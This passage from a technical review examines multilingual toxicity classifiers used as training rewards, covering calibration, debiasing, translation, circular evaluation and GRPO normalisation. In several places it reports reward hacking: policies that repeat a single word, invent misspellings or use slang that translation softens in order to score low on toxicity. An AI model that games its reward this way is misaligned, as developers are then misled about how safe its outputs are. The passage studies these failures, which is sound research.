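Another recent experiment used knowledge editing, which changes selected parameters to alter one specific behaviour. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited six language models to stop them from answering harmful requests. At a strong setting, unsafe answers almost disappeared, but three of the models, Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral, largely repeated a word instead of writing sentences, as in "Car. Car. Car."

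Safety classifiers generally accept repetitive text. Dong and colleagues call this "pseudo-detoxification" and count repetition as a failure alongside unsafe answers. A policy trained to maximise 1 − p, where p is the toxicity score, could also learn to repeat itself, since a repeated harmless word should score near zero. A KL penalty would discourage this.

Edits made in English mostly failed to work in eight other languages. Only Qwen2-7B, edited with one of the two methods tested, kept much of the benefit. This is compatible with the DPO result because the tasks differ. Refusing to explain how to hack a cash machine is a different skill from not continuing a sentence with an insult, and earlier studies also found that refusal transfers poorly between languages. Each edit also used a single example, whereas the DPO study used thousands of pairs. Dan and colleagues cite a 2025 fine-tuning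 study whose results fall in between. Detoxification carried over to other languages, but how well depended on a language's resources, and it could make non-English text worse.

### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when the judge makes the same errors as the classifier used to train the model. The table lists the source of each experiment's training signal and who or what judged toxicity.

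| Study | Method | Training signal | Judge of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Fine-tuning, guided decoding, output filtering | Jigsaw's labelled comments | Crowdworkers |
| Welbl and colleagues | Data filtering, output filtering, guided decoding | Perspective; other toxicity classifiers | Perspective; annotators |
| *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* | DPO | English text pairs | Perspective |
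| Lim and colleagues | SFT, DPO, KTO | Singlish posts; GPT-4o's refusals | LionGuard |
| Dong and colleagues | Knowledge editing | Examples of safe and unsafe answers | Gemini 2.0 Flash, which people checked |

Welbl and colleagues avoided part of the problem by filtering outputs with a separate classifier, so that Perspective would not score outputs it had selected. But that classifier was trained on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw produced, as it did Perspective. The two classifiers can therefore share a bias against AAE or the word "gay". Lim and colleagues also used a judge with close ties to their own work, LionGuard, which comes from GovTech Singapore, where most of them work.

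In an earlier example, training on a flawed reward cut abuse from 80% to 50% of a policy's responses, and the classifier missed all of the abuse that remained. Measured with that same classifier, toxicity seems to fall from 60% to zero. A second classifier that misses a quarter of abuse, independently of the first, would flag 37.5% of responses after training. One that was trained on the same labels as the first and misses 90% of what the first misses would flag only 5%.

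Evaluating a model with the same classifier used to train it also hides false alarms. If the model stops writing harmless sentences about gay people because the classifier penalises them, its toxicity score improves. An independent judge would find no fall in toxicity, and a test that counts such sentences would show the loss.

Hartmann and colleagues describe this as a loop found in much of the field. Researchers used Perspective's scores as labels for datasets such as RealToxicityPrompts, trained models or steering methods on those labels, and then graded the results with Perspective. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann's team sorted by use, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. The team wrote a position paper and did not measure how much the loop inflated any particular result.

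#### Silent retraining

Even a comparison that uses the same classifier can fail if the classifier changes. Google retrained Perspective without offering fixed versions or publishing a list of changes. Rescoring the same texts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues write that the later version also changed the ranking of the 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

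When a model's new score is compared with a rival's score from an older paper, the difference may reflect Google's updates to Perspective as well as the methods. Welbl and colleagues reported a 17-fold improvement on non-toxic prompts over the best earlier method, but they took that method's figures from a 2020 paper, and it is unclear whether Perspective changed in between. Their comparison with their own unfiltered model is more reliable, provided they scored both with the same version. In reinforcement learning, an update during a run would also change the reward without the developer's knowledge.

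### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train one multilingual policy by reinforcement learning, using a classifier whose errors are known, and have native speakers judge the result. A limited search of recent papers found no such experiment, though one may exist.

The researchers would need an open classifier that they can keep fixed. Before training, native speakers would label a sample of the policy's answers in each language and dialect to measure the classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the text it will score. They would label a new sample after training, because the policy's style will have changed.

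Comparing languages is not enough, since German and Hindi differ in much more than classifier accuracy. A better design would train several copies of the policy on the same prompts and add a known error to the reward of each. The derivations for GRPO make predictions that such a design could test:

- Adding 0.1 to every German toxicity score should make no difference if all the answers in a group are in German.
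- Adding 0.1 only to AAE answers should reduce their share if the policy mixes dialects within a group.
- Scoring a chosen set of Hindi insults as harmless should leave them in place or make them more common.

Another copy of the model should get a reward unrelated to toxicity or dialect, because training can make a rare dialect disappear even without classifier errors. Repeating each error in a second language would show whether the effect depends on the error or on the language.

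Judges should rate the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. Speakers of AAE should rate the AAE answers for toxicity and for whether they sound natural. The researchers should also count how often each copy uses the dialect and mentions minority groups, because a copy could stop doing either and still get low toxicity ratings.

The study would take considerable work but would be feasible. The researchers would need about 430 answers per copy in each variety to distinguish a toxicity rate of 10% from one of 5% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Four copies in four varieties would require about 6,900 answers, or 21,000 ratings with three judges each. In their main evaluation, Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 texts per setting, but they collected only 100 per setting to compare dialects, about a quarter of the number the new study would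 need per group.

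## Correcting the classifier

Developers have tried to make the accuracy of toxicity classifiers and guard models more equal across languages and dialects by adding training languages, changing how the model reads text, translating everything into English, rebalancing the training data and recruiting different annotators. Most of the evidence concerns only the classifier's accuracy. In one case, Reinforce-Detoxify, researchers also used the corrected classifier as a reward.

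### Translated training data

*CREST* presents a guard model intended to cover 100 languages without collecting data in each one. To choose the training languages, the paper translates a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages, runs the translations through the multilingual encoder XLM-R, and sorts the languages into eight groups with similar average representations. It then picks from each group one or two languages with plenty of data, 13 in all, and trains XLM-R on about 30,000 English safety examples and their translations. A guard model trained on Hindi should also work in Marathi, because XLM-R represents the two languages similarly.

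On six test sets, the larger CREST model had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and 84.8 in 11 low-resource languages outside its training data. The lowest of the 11 was Icelandic, at 82.6. Training on data translated into a low-resource language was little better than training on another language. In Assamese, a model trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the model trained on Hindi scored slightly higher than the one trained on Sindhi.

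The choice of training language mattered more for some language groups than for others. On Indian languages, a model trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7. On East and Southeast Asian languages, the model trained on Chinese led by less than one point. A comparison with 13 languages picked at random would test more directly whether the grouping helps.

These averages are weak evidence about false alarms. At least three of the six test sets (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2K) consist of harmful requests, so a guard model that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on them. The smaller CREST model had no Javanese training data, yet it scored 91.5 on HarmBench in Javanese and only 80.9 in English, probably because it flags unfamiliar text more readily. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, the two CREST models scored 67.0 and 69.8.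 Flagging every prompt in the original English XSTest, which has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, would give an F1 of about 62.

#### Do translated tests flatter translated training?

CREST's training data and its six non-English test sets were machine-translated. If a translator renders an insult with the same odd phrase in both, the model can learn that phrase and score well without understanding the language. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test with natively collected content, the larger CREST model's F1 was only 56.8, but it scored 81.8 on IndicSafe, which also reflects local norms. WalledGuard, which supports only English, scored 88.1 on the English version of IndicSafe but only 67.4 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, so the latter's content seems to be difficult in itself.

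To train the Opir family of guard models, Stepanov and Smechov had a language model write unsafe prompts for each of the 996 labels in their list of harms, added harmless examples and answers, and translated the data into 23 languages. They also used part of WildGuard's English training data. The PolyGuard test draws on translations of WildGuard data, so readers can compare a model's scores on similar material in English and in 17 languages. The table gives F1 averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, in percent.

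| Guard model | English prompts (WildGuard) | Multilingual prompts (PolyGuard) | English answers (WildGuard) | Multilingual answers (PolyGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opir, small multilingual | 94.9 | 58.7 | 91.9 | 68.8 |
| Opir, larger multilingual | 88.8 | 69.4 | 85.2 | 81.5 |
| PolyGuard, small | 89.0 | 87.4 | 85.3 | 82.5 |
| PolyGuard, large | 90.3 | 90.7 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

The Opir models were trained on translations but still did not do well on a translated test, where the small one lost 36 points on prompts. PolyGuard's scores hardly changed, but it had advantages. Its developers trained it on 1.91 million examples in the same 17 languages, combining human-checked translations of WildGuard's data with real multilingual conversations, and they built the test from similar sources. Even the small PolyGuard is several times the size of the small Opir. The comparison therefore can't show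 whether the real conversations made the difference, although they are the part of PolyGuard's data that could teach it insults with no English equivalent.

### A classifier for 1,600 languages

OmniTOX has the widest coverage so far. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of Meta's work on machine translation. It is meant to catch translations that are more toxic than the original. It counts a sentence as toxic if it contains profanity or may incite hatred, violence or abuse against a person or group.

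OmniTOX's definition differs from Perspective's, which concerns how readers are likely to react. Under OmniTOX's definition, friendly swearing can count as toxic. A classifier that applied this definition perfectly could therefore still penalise the AAE sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" more than its mainstream equivalent.

OmniTOX has two parts. An encoder called OmniSONAR converts a sentence in any of 1,600 languages into 1,024 numbers, and sentences with the same meaning should get similar numbers whatever their language. A small network with about 590,000 parameters turns these numbers into a toxicity score. Alastruey and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained only the network, on 60,194 labelled sentences in 30 languages. About 40% of the sentences were in English or Spanish. Once the encoder had processed the sentences, training took about five minutes, so a developer with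 labels in another language could add them and retrain the network quickly.

Across the 30 languages, the average AUC was 0.860, compared with 0.798 for MuTox, an earlier classifier. The AUC for individual languages ranged from 0.664 to 0.972. Most of the improvement came from the better encoder. Replacing only MuTox's encoder raised the AUC on the combined test set from 0.787 to 0.839, and tuning the small network raised it further to 0.845.

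Nobody has validated OmniTOX in the other 1,570 or so languages. The closest evidence comes from a version that Alastruey and colleagues trained only on English and Spanish and tested in all 30 languages. Its average AUC was 0.821 and its lowest was 0.623. Accuracy is probably lower in the untested languages, because languages without labelled toxicity data tend to have less text for the encoder to learn from. The test sets were also small, with 137 to 245 sentences in most languages. If 30 of 137 sentences were toxic, an AUC of 0.86 would have a margin of error of about ±0.09.

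The AUC on the combined test set was lower than the average AUC for the separate languages, by 0.015 for OmniTOX and 0.028 for the version trained on two languages. Language offsets would lower the combined AUC, because the combined test compares toxic sentences in one language with harmless sentences in another. But English and Spanish make up about 36% of the test sentences, so lower AUCs in those two languages could also explain the difference. A developer using one threshold for every language would need to know which explanation is right.

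Alastruey and colleagues point out that the encoder was not trained to preserve differences in toxicity. If an insult and a mild criticism mean nearly the same thing, the encoder may give them numbers too similar for the small network to tell them apart. The same property could reduce dialect bias if an AAE sentence and its mainstream equivalent got similar numbers, but this would need to be tested on AAE. OmniTOX also scores sentences one at a time, so it can miss abuse that builds up over a longer answer.

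### Reading characters instead of word pieces

Dan and colleagues note that Perspective's 2022 design handles unusual spellings with Charformer, an encoder that reads bytes. At each position, Charformer estimates how useful blocks of different lengths are and passes on a weighted mixture of them. Because it learns the weights during training, it can give similar representations to words that share most of their letters, such as "stupid" and "stuupid".

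Misspellings matter more when a classifier supplies a reward than when it scores a fixed collection of comments. A policy that loses reward for an insult may produce a misspelling that the classifier does not recognise, and training would then reinforce the misspelling. Lees and colleagues reported that their model did better than strong baselines on disguised words, emoji-based hate and code-switched text. However, they tested the classifier on fixed texts, whereas a policy in training can keep producing new spellings.

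Reading text as bytes does not give a classifier the meaning of an unfamiliar word. A byte-level model might catch "presstitutes" because it shares most of its letters with "prostitutes", but many local slurs resemble no English insult. The byte-level design doesn't seem to have removed Perspective's German offset either, since Nogara and colleagues still found high German scores in late 2023, after Lees and colleagues had published the design. In Yang's experiment, reading one character at a time narrowed the AAE accuracy gap in some language models and widened it in others.

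### Translating into English first

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared translating texts into English with classifying them in the original language. It covered 17 languages and used texts that people had written and labelled. The result depended on whether a classifier trained on similar text in the original language was available:

- Against classifiers trained on a different kind of text, translation gave the higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages.
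- Against classifiers trained on the same kind of text as the test, translation won in 3 of 7 languages.

The first comparison somewhat favoured translation because it used the best result among all combinations of translation system and English classifier, whereas in some languages, such as Kannada and Telugu, only one of the classifiers tested could process the original text. When the researchers used the same multilingual classifier for both approaches, translation still performed better in 12 of 16 languages.

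Translation helped most in languages with plenty of text and good translation systems, and less in low-resource languages, which need it more. Alastruey and colleagues estimated how well their system translates Bible passages into English from 1,560 languages. The system conveyed the core meaning most of the time for about 440 languages, and its translations were good for only about 130. The Bible contains little modern slang, so translation probably preserves insults well in fewer languages.

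Translating every answer into English before computing the reward lets the same English classifier score them all, which removes offsets such as the one Nogara and colleagues found in German. GRPO already cancels an offset when all the answers in a group are in one language, so translation helps mainly with yes/no rewards and groups that mix languages.

Translation can also change how toxic a text is. Alastruey and colleagues call these changes "added" and "deleted" toxicity, and concentrate on added toxicity because users of translation systems object to it more. When a reward is computed from a translation, added toxicity causes a harmless answer to be penalised, while deleted toxicity leaves abuse unpenalised. The policy could learn to exploit either error, for example by using slang that the translator turns into polite English.

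Automatic measures of translation quality may not reveal this problem. In one of Alastruey and colleagues' examples, a system left out "man" when translating "Sorry man, I am going to Shirdi" from English into Swedish. The translation scored much higher on the automatic measures than it did with human raters. Such small differences in tone can distinguish an insult from a criticism, or banter from abuse.

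#### Translators that refuse

*Translate, then Detect* reports that the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B sometimes refused to translate offensive text, as HaloGuard's translation model did. If this happened during reinforcement learning, the English classifier would score the polite refusal instead of the policy's answer, so the most abusive answers could receive a higher reward than mildly rude ones.

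The researchers fine-tuned Llama on translation data, and human reviewers found no refusals from the tuned model in five languages. Fine-tuning also made the pipeline more accurate in high-resource languages but sometimes less accurate in low-resource ones. A developer could instead detect refusals and exclude those answers from the update, but would need to check the detector in each language. Only 40% of the refusals it flagged in Levantine Arabic were real, compared with 100% in German and Thai.

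Ordinary toxicity classifiers did better than language-model judges on text translated from six of seven low-resource languages.

### Debiasing the training data

Translation can't correct a classifier's bias against the word "gay" or against AAE, because those errors occur within English. In 2018, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw proposed a remedy for identity terms, which their classifier had learned to treat as signs of toxicity because they appeared so often in abusive comments. The team added harmless Wikipedia text containing the terms until each term was no more common in toxic text than in harmless text of similar length. They reported less bias and no loss of overall accuracy.

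The amount of text needed depends on how skewed the data is. Suppose 10% of all comments are toxic, but 30% of those containing a certain identity term are (90 of 300). Adding 600 harmless comments that contain the term lowers that share to 10%.

This works for words on a list. Dialect is harder, because it includes grammar and spelling, and because the labels on AAE text are in doubt. Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested several automatic debiasing methods in 2021 and found they had limited success against bias in toxicity classifiers. Some of these methods reduce the influence of examples that a classifier can get right from superficial clues, but they do not correct the label on a harmless AAE tweet that annotators marked as toxic. As a trial, Zhou and colleagues changed the labels of AAE tweets with the help of machine translations into mainstream English. This weakened the link between dialect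 and toxicity, and they concluded that relabelling worked better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels.

Opir uses a newer version of the balancing idea. Stepanov and Smechov included 24 labels for safe text and wrote examples that mention dangerous or offensive subjects without being harmful, such as replies that condemn hate speech. The larger English Opir model assigned the right category to 94% of XSTest prompts, but to only 33% of prompts in the hardest part of OR-Bench, another test of harmless requests that look dangerous. These aren't false-positive rates, because a wrong category isn't always a false alarm. But the gap between two similar tests suggests that balancing helps mostly with the kinds of harmless text that developers think to include.

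#### Reinforce-Detoxify

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, used a classifier designed to have less identity bias as a reward. They trained BERT, a 110-million-parameter encoder, on Jigsaw's Civil Comments data to predict whether a comment was toxic, what kind of toxicity it contained, and whether it mentioned a gender, religion, race or ethnicity, or sexual orientation. The six tasks shared the encoder, and each had its own output layer. They trained the model for two rounds on the five harder tasks, then for three rounds on all six.

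The aim was to teach the encoder to distinguish mentioning Muslims from attacking them. It is not obvious that this should work, because predicting identities also makes the encoder represent them more clearly, and the toxicity output could use that information to flag more harmless mentions.

Faal and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, as the policy. It continued English prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with up to 20 tokens, and received a positive reward for non-toxic text and a negative one for toxic text. They trained it with PPO but without a value model. The baseline was the reward for the policy's continuation when it always chose the most likely token. After each step, the program raised β if the policy had moved further from the original model than a set target, and lowered it if the policy was closer.

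The table shows how often at least one of 20 continuations had a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. DAPT is an alternative method that continues GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic text. The identity prompts come from BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia. Higher perplexity again suggests less fluent text.

| Prompts | Toxic, GPT-2 | Toxic, DAPT | Toxic, Reinforce-Detoxify | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, Reinforce-Detoxify |
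|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 70.0% | 45.4% | 4.0% | – | – |
| Non-toxic | 23.4% | 13.9% | 0.5% | – | – |
| Women | 52.5% | 29.8% | 2.2% | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 43.4% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 24.8% | 1.8% | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| European Americans | 37.4% | 20.8% | 1.8% | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 20.9% | 3.4% | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 28.0% | 2.0% | 81.1 | 74.2 |
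| Religions | 45.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity fell sharply for every group, and the gap between African Americans and European Americans disappeared. Asian Americans and European Americans started with the same rate, but the rate for Asian Americans ended almost twice as high, although both were low. Fluency clearly worsened only on religion, where perplexity rose by about a third.

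These results don't show that debiasing the reward helped. Multitask training raised the classifier's F1 on toxicity from 76.6 to 89.4, but Faal and colleagues did not train a policy with the single-task classifier for comparison. They also did not report the classifier's false-positive rate on comments that mention identities. Quark, which used ordinary Perspective scores as its reward, reduced toxicity by a similar amount on different prompts, so a large reduction doesn't require a debiased reward.

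Low toxicity after a prompt about a group also does not mean that the model still writes about that group. In one example, the prompt was about two Asian girls talking, and the trained policy continued it by describing a film studio and its project. Counting how often the continuations stayed on the subject would have tested the claim about identity bias more directly.

When Faal and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the policy produced strings such as "cour cour cour", so debiasing did not stop it from exploiting the reward. They did not test AAE or any language other than English, and they measured toxicity with Perspective, which comes from the same company as the training data.

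### Native speakers and disagreement in the labels

Faal and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half its annotators had called it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none had. This excluded the comments that some annotators, but fewer than half, had called toxic, about 396,000 of 1.8 million (22%). Reclaimed slurs and friendly AAE insults could easily fall into this group. A classifier trained without such comments still has to score similar ones when a policy generates them.

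One remedy is to have people who speak the variety label the text. Sap and colleagues found that merely telling annotators a tweet's dialect changes their ratings, and native speakers do not need to be told. The OmniTOX experiments give a rough idea of how much labels in each language help. Adding about 1,300 labelled sentences in each of 28 languages to the English and Spanish data raised the average AUC from 0.821 to 0.854, with the same encoder and network. The lowest AUC for any language rose from 0.623 to 0.682, which is still poor. The experiments did not compare native speakers with other annotators.

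Developers can also keep disagreement in the labels instead of settling it by majority vote. If a share q of the annotators call a text toxic, the classifier can train on q directly. The usual training loss,

−[q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p)],

is lowest when the score p equals q. Take the earlier example, in which only the quarter of annotators from the community consider a reclaimed slur harmless. A majority label teaches the classifier a score near 1 and a reward near 0. Training on the share gives a score of 0.75 and a reward of 0.25. This is less extreme, but the community is still outvoted, and the score is the same as for an insult that a random three quarters of all annotators call toxic.

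A classifier with a separate output for each group of annotators could distinguish these two cases. In the example, the community's output would be near 0 and the other output near 1, and the developer could use the community's output for text in the community's dialect. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that tuning classifiers to individual people improved accuracy by 86% on average. A single policy that serves many users can't follow each person's standard, so a developer would still have to decide whose judgement sets the reward.

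Separate outputs also need enough labels from each group. If a quarter of available annotators belong to the community and five randomly chosen annotators rate each text, about 24% of texts will have no rating from the community. To avoid this, developers would have to assign community members to texts in the dialect, which requires identifying those texts before anyone has labelled them.

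## Correcting the reward and the training run

A developer who can't retrain a classifier can still change how its scores become rewards, or change other parts of the training run. Most of these remedies come from other tasks. A limited search of papers and laboratory reports from 2025 and 2026 found only one method that calibrates rewards by language in multilingual reinforcement learning, and its reward measures similarity to a reference answer, not toxicity. None of the reward methods in Lemofouet and colleagues' review recalibrates a toxicity score by language. The remedies in this section are therefore untested for multilingual toxicity rewards. Numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a source is cited.

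### Recalibrating scores by language

Platt scaling corrects the scores in each language with two numbers, c and d. It converts the toxicity score p into a logit, z = log [p / (1 − p)], and computes a new score:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c·z + d))).

Native speakers label a sample of texts, and the developer chooses the c and d that best fit the labels. Changing d moves all the scores up or down, which can correct an offset. Changing c spreads the scores out or squeezes them together. Spreading them out can correct low sensitivity, but it also increases the noise.

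Suppose that in some language, 20% of the texts that score 0.7 are toxic and 5% of the texts that score 0.3 are toxic. Then c = 0.92 and d = −2.17 fit both points.

| Original score | Corrected score | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
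| 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

Platt scaling with a positive slope c never changes the order of two scores. If a harmless answer has a toxicity score of 0.55 and a toxic one has 0.45, the toxic answer still gets the higher reward after scaling, though its lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03.

Converting scores to logits before Platt scaling matters when a classifier was trained on artificially balanced data. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) found that Platt scaling worked poorly on plain probabilities, but on logits it was second only to an exact correction. For scores calibrated as if half of all texts were toxic, as Perspective's are, the exact correction is the Bayes' rule correction given earlier, which sets c to 1 and d to log [b / (1 − b)], where b is the true share of toxic texts.

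Isotonic regression replaces the two numbers with a staircase. With y equal to 1 for toxic texts and 0 for harmless ones, it finds the function f that minimises

Σ (f(p_i) − y_i)², where f never decreases as p rises.

Suppose 12 of 100 texts with scores from 0.4 to 0.5 are toxic, but only 8 of 100 with scores from 0.5 to 0.6 are. Because the higher-scoring band has a smaller share of toxic texts, isotonic regression merges the two bands and gives both a score of 0.10. This can turn a wrong ranking into a tie, but it can't rank the harmless answer above the toxic one. If every answer in a GRPO group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group.

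Sources disagree about whether Platt scaling or isotonic regression works better with small samples. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) recommends Platt scaling when labels are scarce, because isotonic regression can overfit. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found that isotonic regression did better with only tens of labels and very few positive cases. Neither paper is about toxicity, so a developer would have to compare both methods on labelled texts not used for fitting.

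Calibration may also be the wrong target for a reward. By Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, a calibrated classifier can penalise harmless speech more in a language with more abuse. An alternative is to set the average harmless text to 0 and the average toxic text to 1 in every language:

p′ = (p − h) / (t − h),

where h and t are the two averages in that language. If h is 0.15 and t is 0.45, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.50. This equalises the offset and the sensitivity directly, but makes the noise 3.3 times as large. For a dialect, the developer would also need to recognise which answers are in that dialect before correcting their scores.

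### Thresholds by language and the cost of setting them

For a yes/no reward, the simplest correction is a separate threshold for each language, chosen so that the same share of harmless texts in every language scores above it. In the earlier example with six comments, an offset of 0.2 raised the false-positive rate from 0 to 33% at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would cancel the offset and return the rate to 0. If the classifier ranks texts badly, however, a higher threshold reduces false positives only by missing more abuse.

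Researchers don't always adjust thresholds this way. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of social media conversations with the chatbot Grok, applied the same Detoxify thresholds, including 0.9 for general toxicity, to English and six other languages. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026), which modeled cultural values rather than detecting toxicity, tuned thresholds for Sinhala by repeatedly holding out a fifth of the training data. It found that unequal thresholds worked better for the model than using 0.5 throughout.

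Good thresholds need a lot of labels. If a classifier flags 16 of 200 harmless texts, the measured false-positive rate is 8%, and the 95% interval is

0.08 ± 1.96 · √(0.08 · 0.92 / 200),

or roughly 4% to 12%. A second language with a measured rate of 4% might not really differ. Halving the interval takes 800 texts. A low target is harder still. If a threshold lets the classifier flag only 4 of 200 harmless texts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

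Measuring how often a classifier misses abuse takes more labeling than measuring how often it flags harmless text. If 10% of a policy's answers are toxic, native speakers must label about 2,000 to find 200 toxic ones. Even 200 harmless texts in each of the 119 languages and dialects that Qwen3Guard supports would take 71,400 ratings with three annotators per text.

### Normalising rewards

GRPO already normalises rewards by prompt. Developers could also normalise them by language:

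r′ = (r − m_L) / s_L,

where m_L and s_L are the mean and standard deviation of recent rewards in language L. If all the answers in a group are in one language, GRPO then removes both numbers again, and the advantages are exactly what they would have been. The same is true of the rescaling to harmless and toxic averages, when toxicity is the only reward. *CroCo* (2026), which trains on preferred and rejected answers that a model wrote itself, makes the same point about reward models: when all comparisons are within one language, the scores need not be calibrated across languages.

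Normalising by language matters when a group mixes languages. Subtracting m_L then removes the classifier's offset between languages, but also any real difference in toxicity. If the policy's German answers are 0.05 more toxic than its English ones and the classifier adds another 0.085, the subtraction removes all 0.135.

#### Calibration with matched texts

Matched texts avoid this problem. Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, had a policy answer each question in several languages and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. The similarity scores differed between languages even when the meaning was the same. To correct them, the researchers translated 30 reference answers for each pair of languages and computed

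r = s − λ · (μ_pair − μ_all),

where s is the raw similarity, μ_pair the average score of the matched answers for that language pair, μ_all the average over all pairs, and λ the strength of the correction. In one example, a Korean answer scored 0.937 and a more informative Chinese answer 0.934. After correction they scored 0.905 and 0.926, so the Chinese answer moved ahead. A second version replaced each score with its position in the distribution for that language pair.

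With the first correction, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 32.15 on five multilingual benchmarks, compared with 30.42 after ordinary GRPO. But Guo and colleagues did not report a run with mixed-language groups and uncorrected scores, so the gain may come from mixing the languages. The improvement on a small Llama model was not statistically significant.

A developer could adapt this to toxicity by translating a set of harmless texts and subtracting the average difference in their scores. Thirty texts may be too few. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimated average has a margin of error of about 0.05, which is large compared with the German gap of 0.085. Subtracting 0.085 would lower AlgorithmWatch's German score for the gay man's sentence only from 0.71 to about 0.63, because the correction removes an average error and most of that sentence's error is specific to its wording.

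#### When division enlarges noise

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which enlarges classifier noise when the group's answers are all about equally harmless. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

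*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the resulting noise that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Other things being equal, a group with a quarter of the standard deviation has a limit 16 times as high. Experiments also show that dividing by the standard deviation can do harm when graded rewards are noisy and close together. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division raised a Llama model's win rate on a chat benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%, but made little difference in maths, where the rewards were reliable yes/no verdicts. *Part I* (2025) likewise found that training was more stable without division when rewards were highly concentrated.

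With yes/no rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards could help languages in which the classifier misses more abuse. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in large groups, GRPO weights a small improvement by 1 / √(q(1 − q)), where q can stand for the share of answers that the classifier flags. If the classifier flags 9% of answers in one language and 2% in another because it misses more abuse in the second, the weights are 3.5 and 7.1. Removing the division would remove the second language's extra weight, but that weight applies to false alarms as much as to real abuse.

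*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a compromise in which each group's mean is subtracted but the result is divided by the standard deviation of a larger batch containing many groups, so groups with nearly equal rewards keep small advantages. With this method, languages with widely spread scores would dominate the update in a multilingual batch. Dobler and colleagues dropped the division in their multilingual experiments and chose each task's training language at random with equal probability, which balances the number of prompts across languages but not the size of the updates.

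### Combining several classifiers

A developer can average the scores of several classifiers or use the highest (worst-case) toxicity score. For yes/no verdicts, the equivalents are taking a majority vote and flagging a text if any classifier flags it. The table assumes three classifiers that each flag 8% of harmless texts and miss 40% of toxic ones.

| Rule | False positives, independent errors | False negatives, independent errors | False positives and negatives, identical errors |
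|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 8% | 40% | 8% and 40% |
| Majority of three | 1.8% | 35.2% | 8% and 40% |
| Any of three | 22.1% | 6.4% | 8% and 40% |

The worst-case rule suits a language in which different classifiers miss different kinds of abuse, but it is a poor choice for African American English (AAE), where one biased classifier is enough to penalise a harmless answer.

Real classifiers fall somewhere between independent and identical errors. If each score has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two classifiers have correlation ρ, the average of k scores has an error of

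σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / k).

Averaging the scores of three classifiers with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the reduction is only 11%, and adding more classifiers can't raise it above 16%. Averaging doesn't reduce an offset that all the classifiers share.

Classifiers are likely to share errors because their developers reuse data and labels. Perspective and Detoxify both depend on Jigsaw's labels, while PolyGuard and Opir both use WildGuard's data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes labelling training data by a vote among several Qwen models, which can't remove a mistake they all make. The resulting labels matched a human-labelled sample with an F1 above 0.9, but the report gives no separate F1 for each language.

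The worst-case rule will also be stricter in English than in Swahili if a developer uses three classifiers in English but only one of them supports Swahili, even if each classifier is equally accurate in every language it supports.

### Trusting the classifier less where it is uncertain

Another option is to give toxicity less weight in languages where the classifier is unreliable:

reward = helpfulness + w_L · (1 − p).

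A smaller w_L reduces the damage from false alarms and noise, but it also reduces the penalty for real abuse. In the earlier example of a blunt and a polite answer, cutting w_L from 1 to 0.4 would put the blunt answer ahead by 0.02, even with an accurate classifier.

Giving the classifier's score a smaller weight in badly served languages would leave their speakers with less protection because developers had collected less data for them. Low sensitivity already weakens the penalty in those languages, and a smaller weight would weaken it further. This concern is much weaker when a classifier ranks text no better than chance, because its score then offers no protection to lose. If a classifier is merely mediocre, a developer should probably use labeled data to improve it before lowering its weight.

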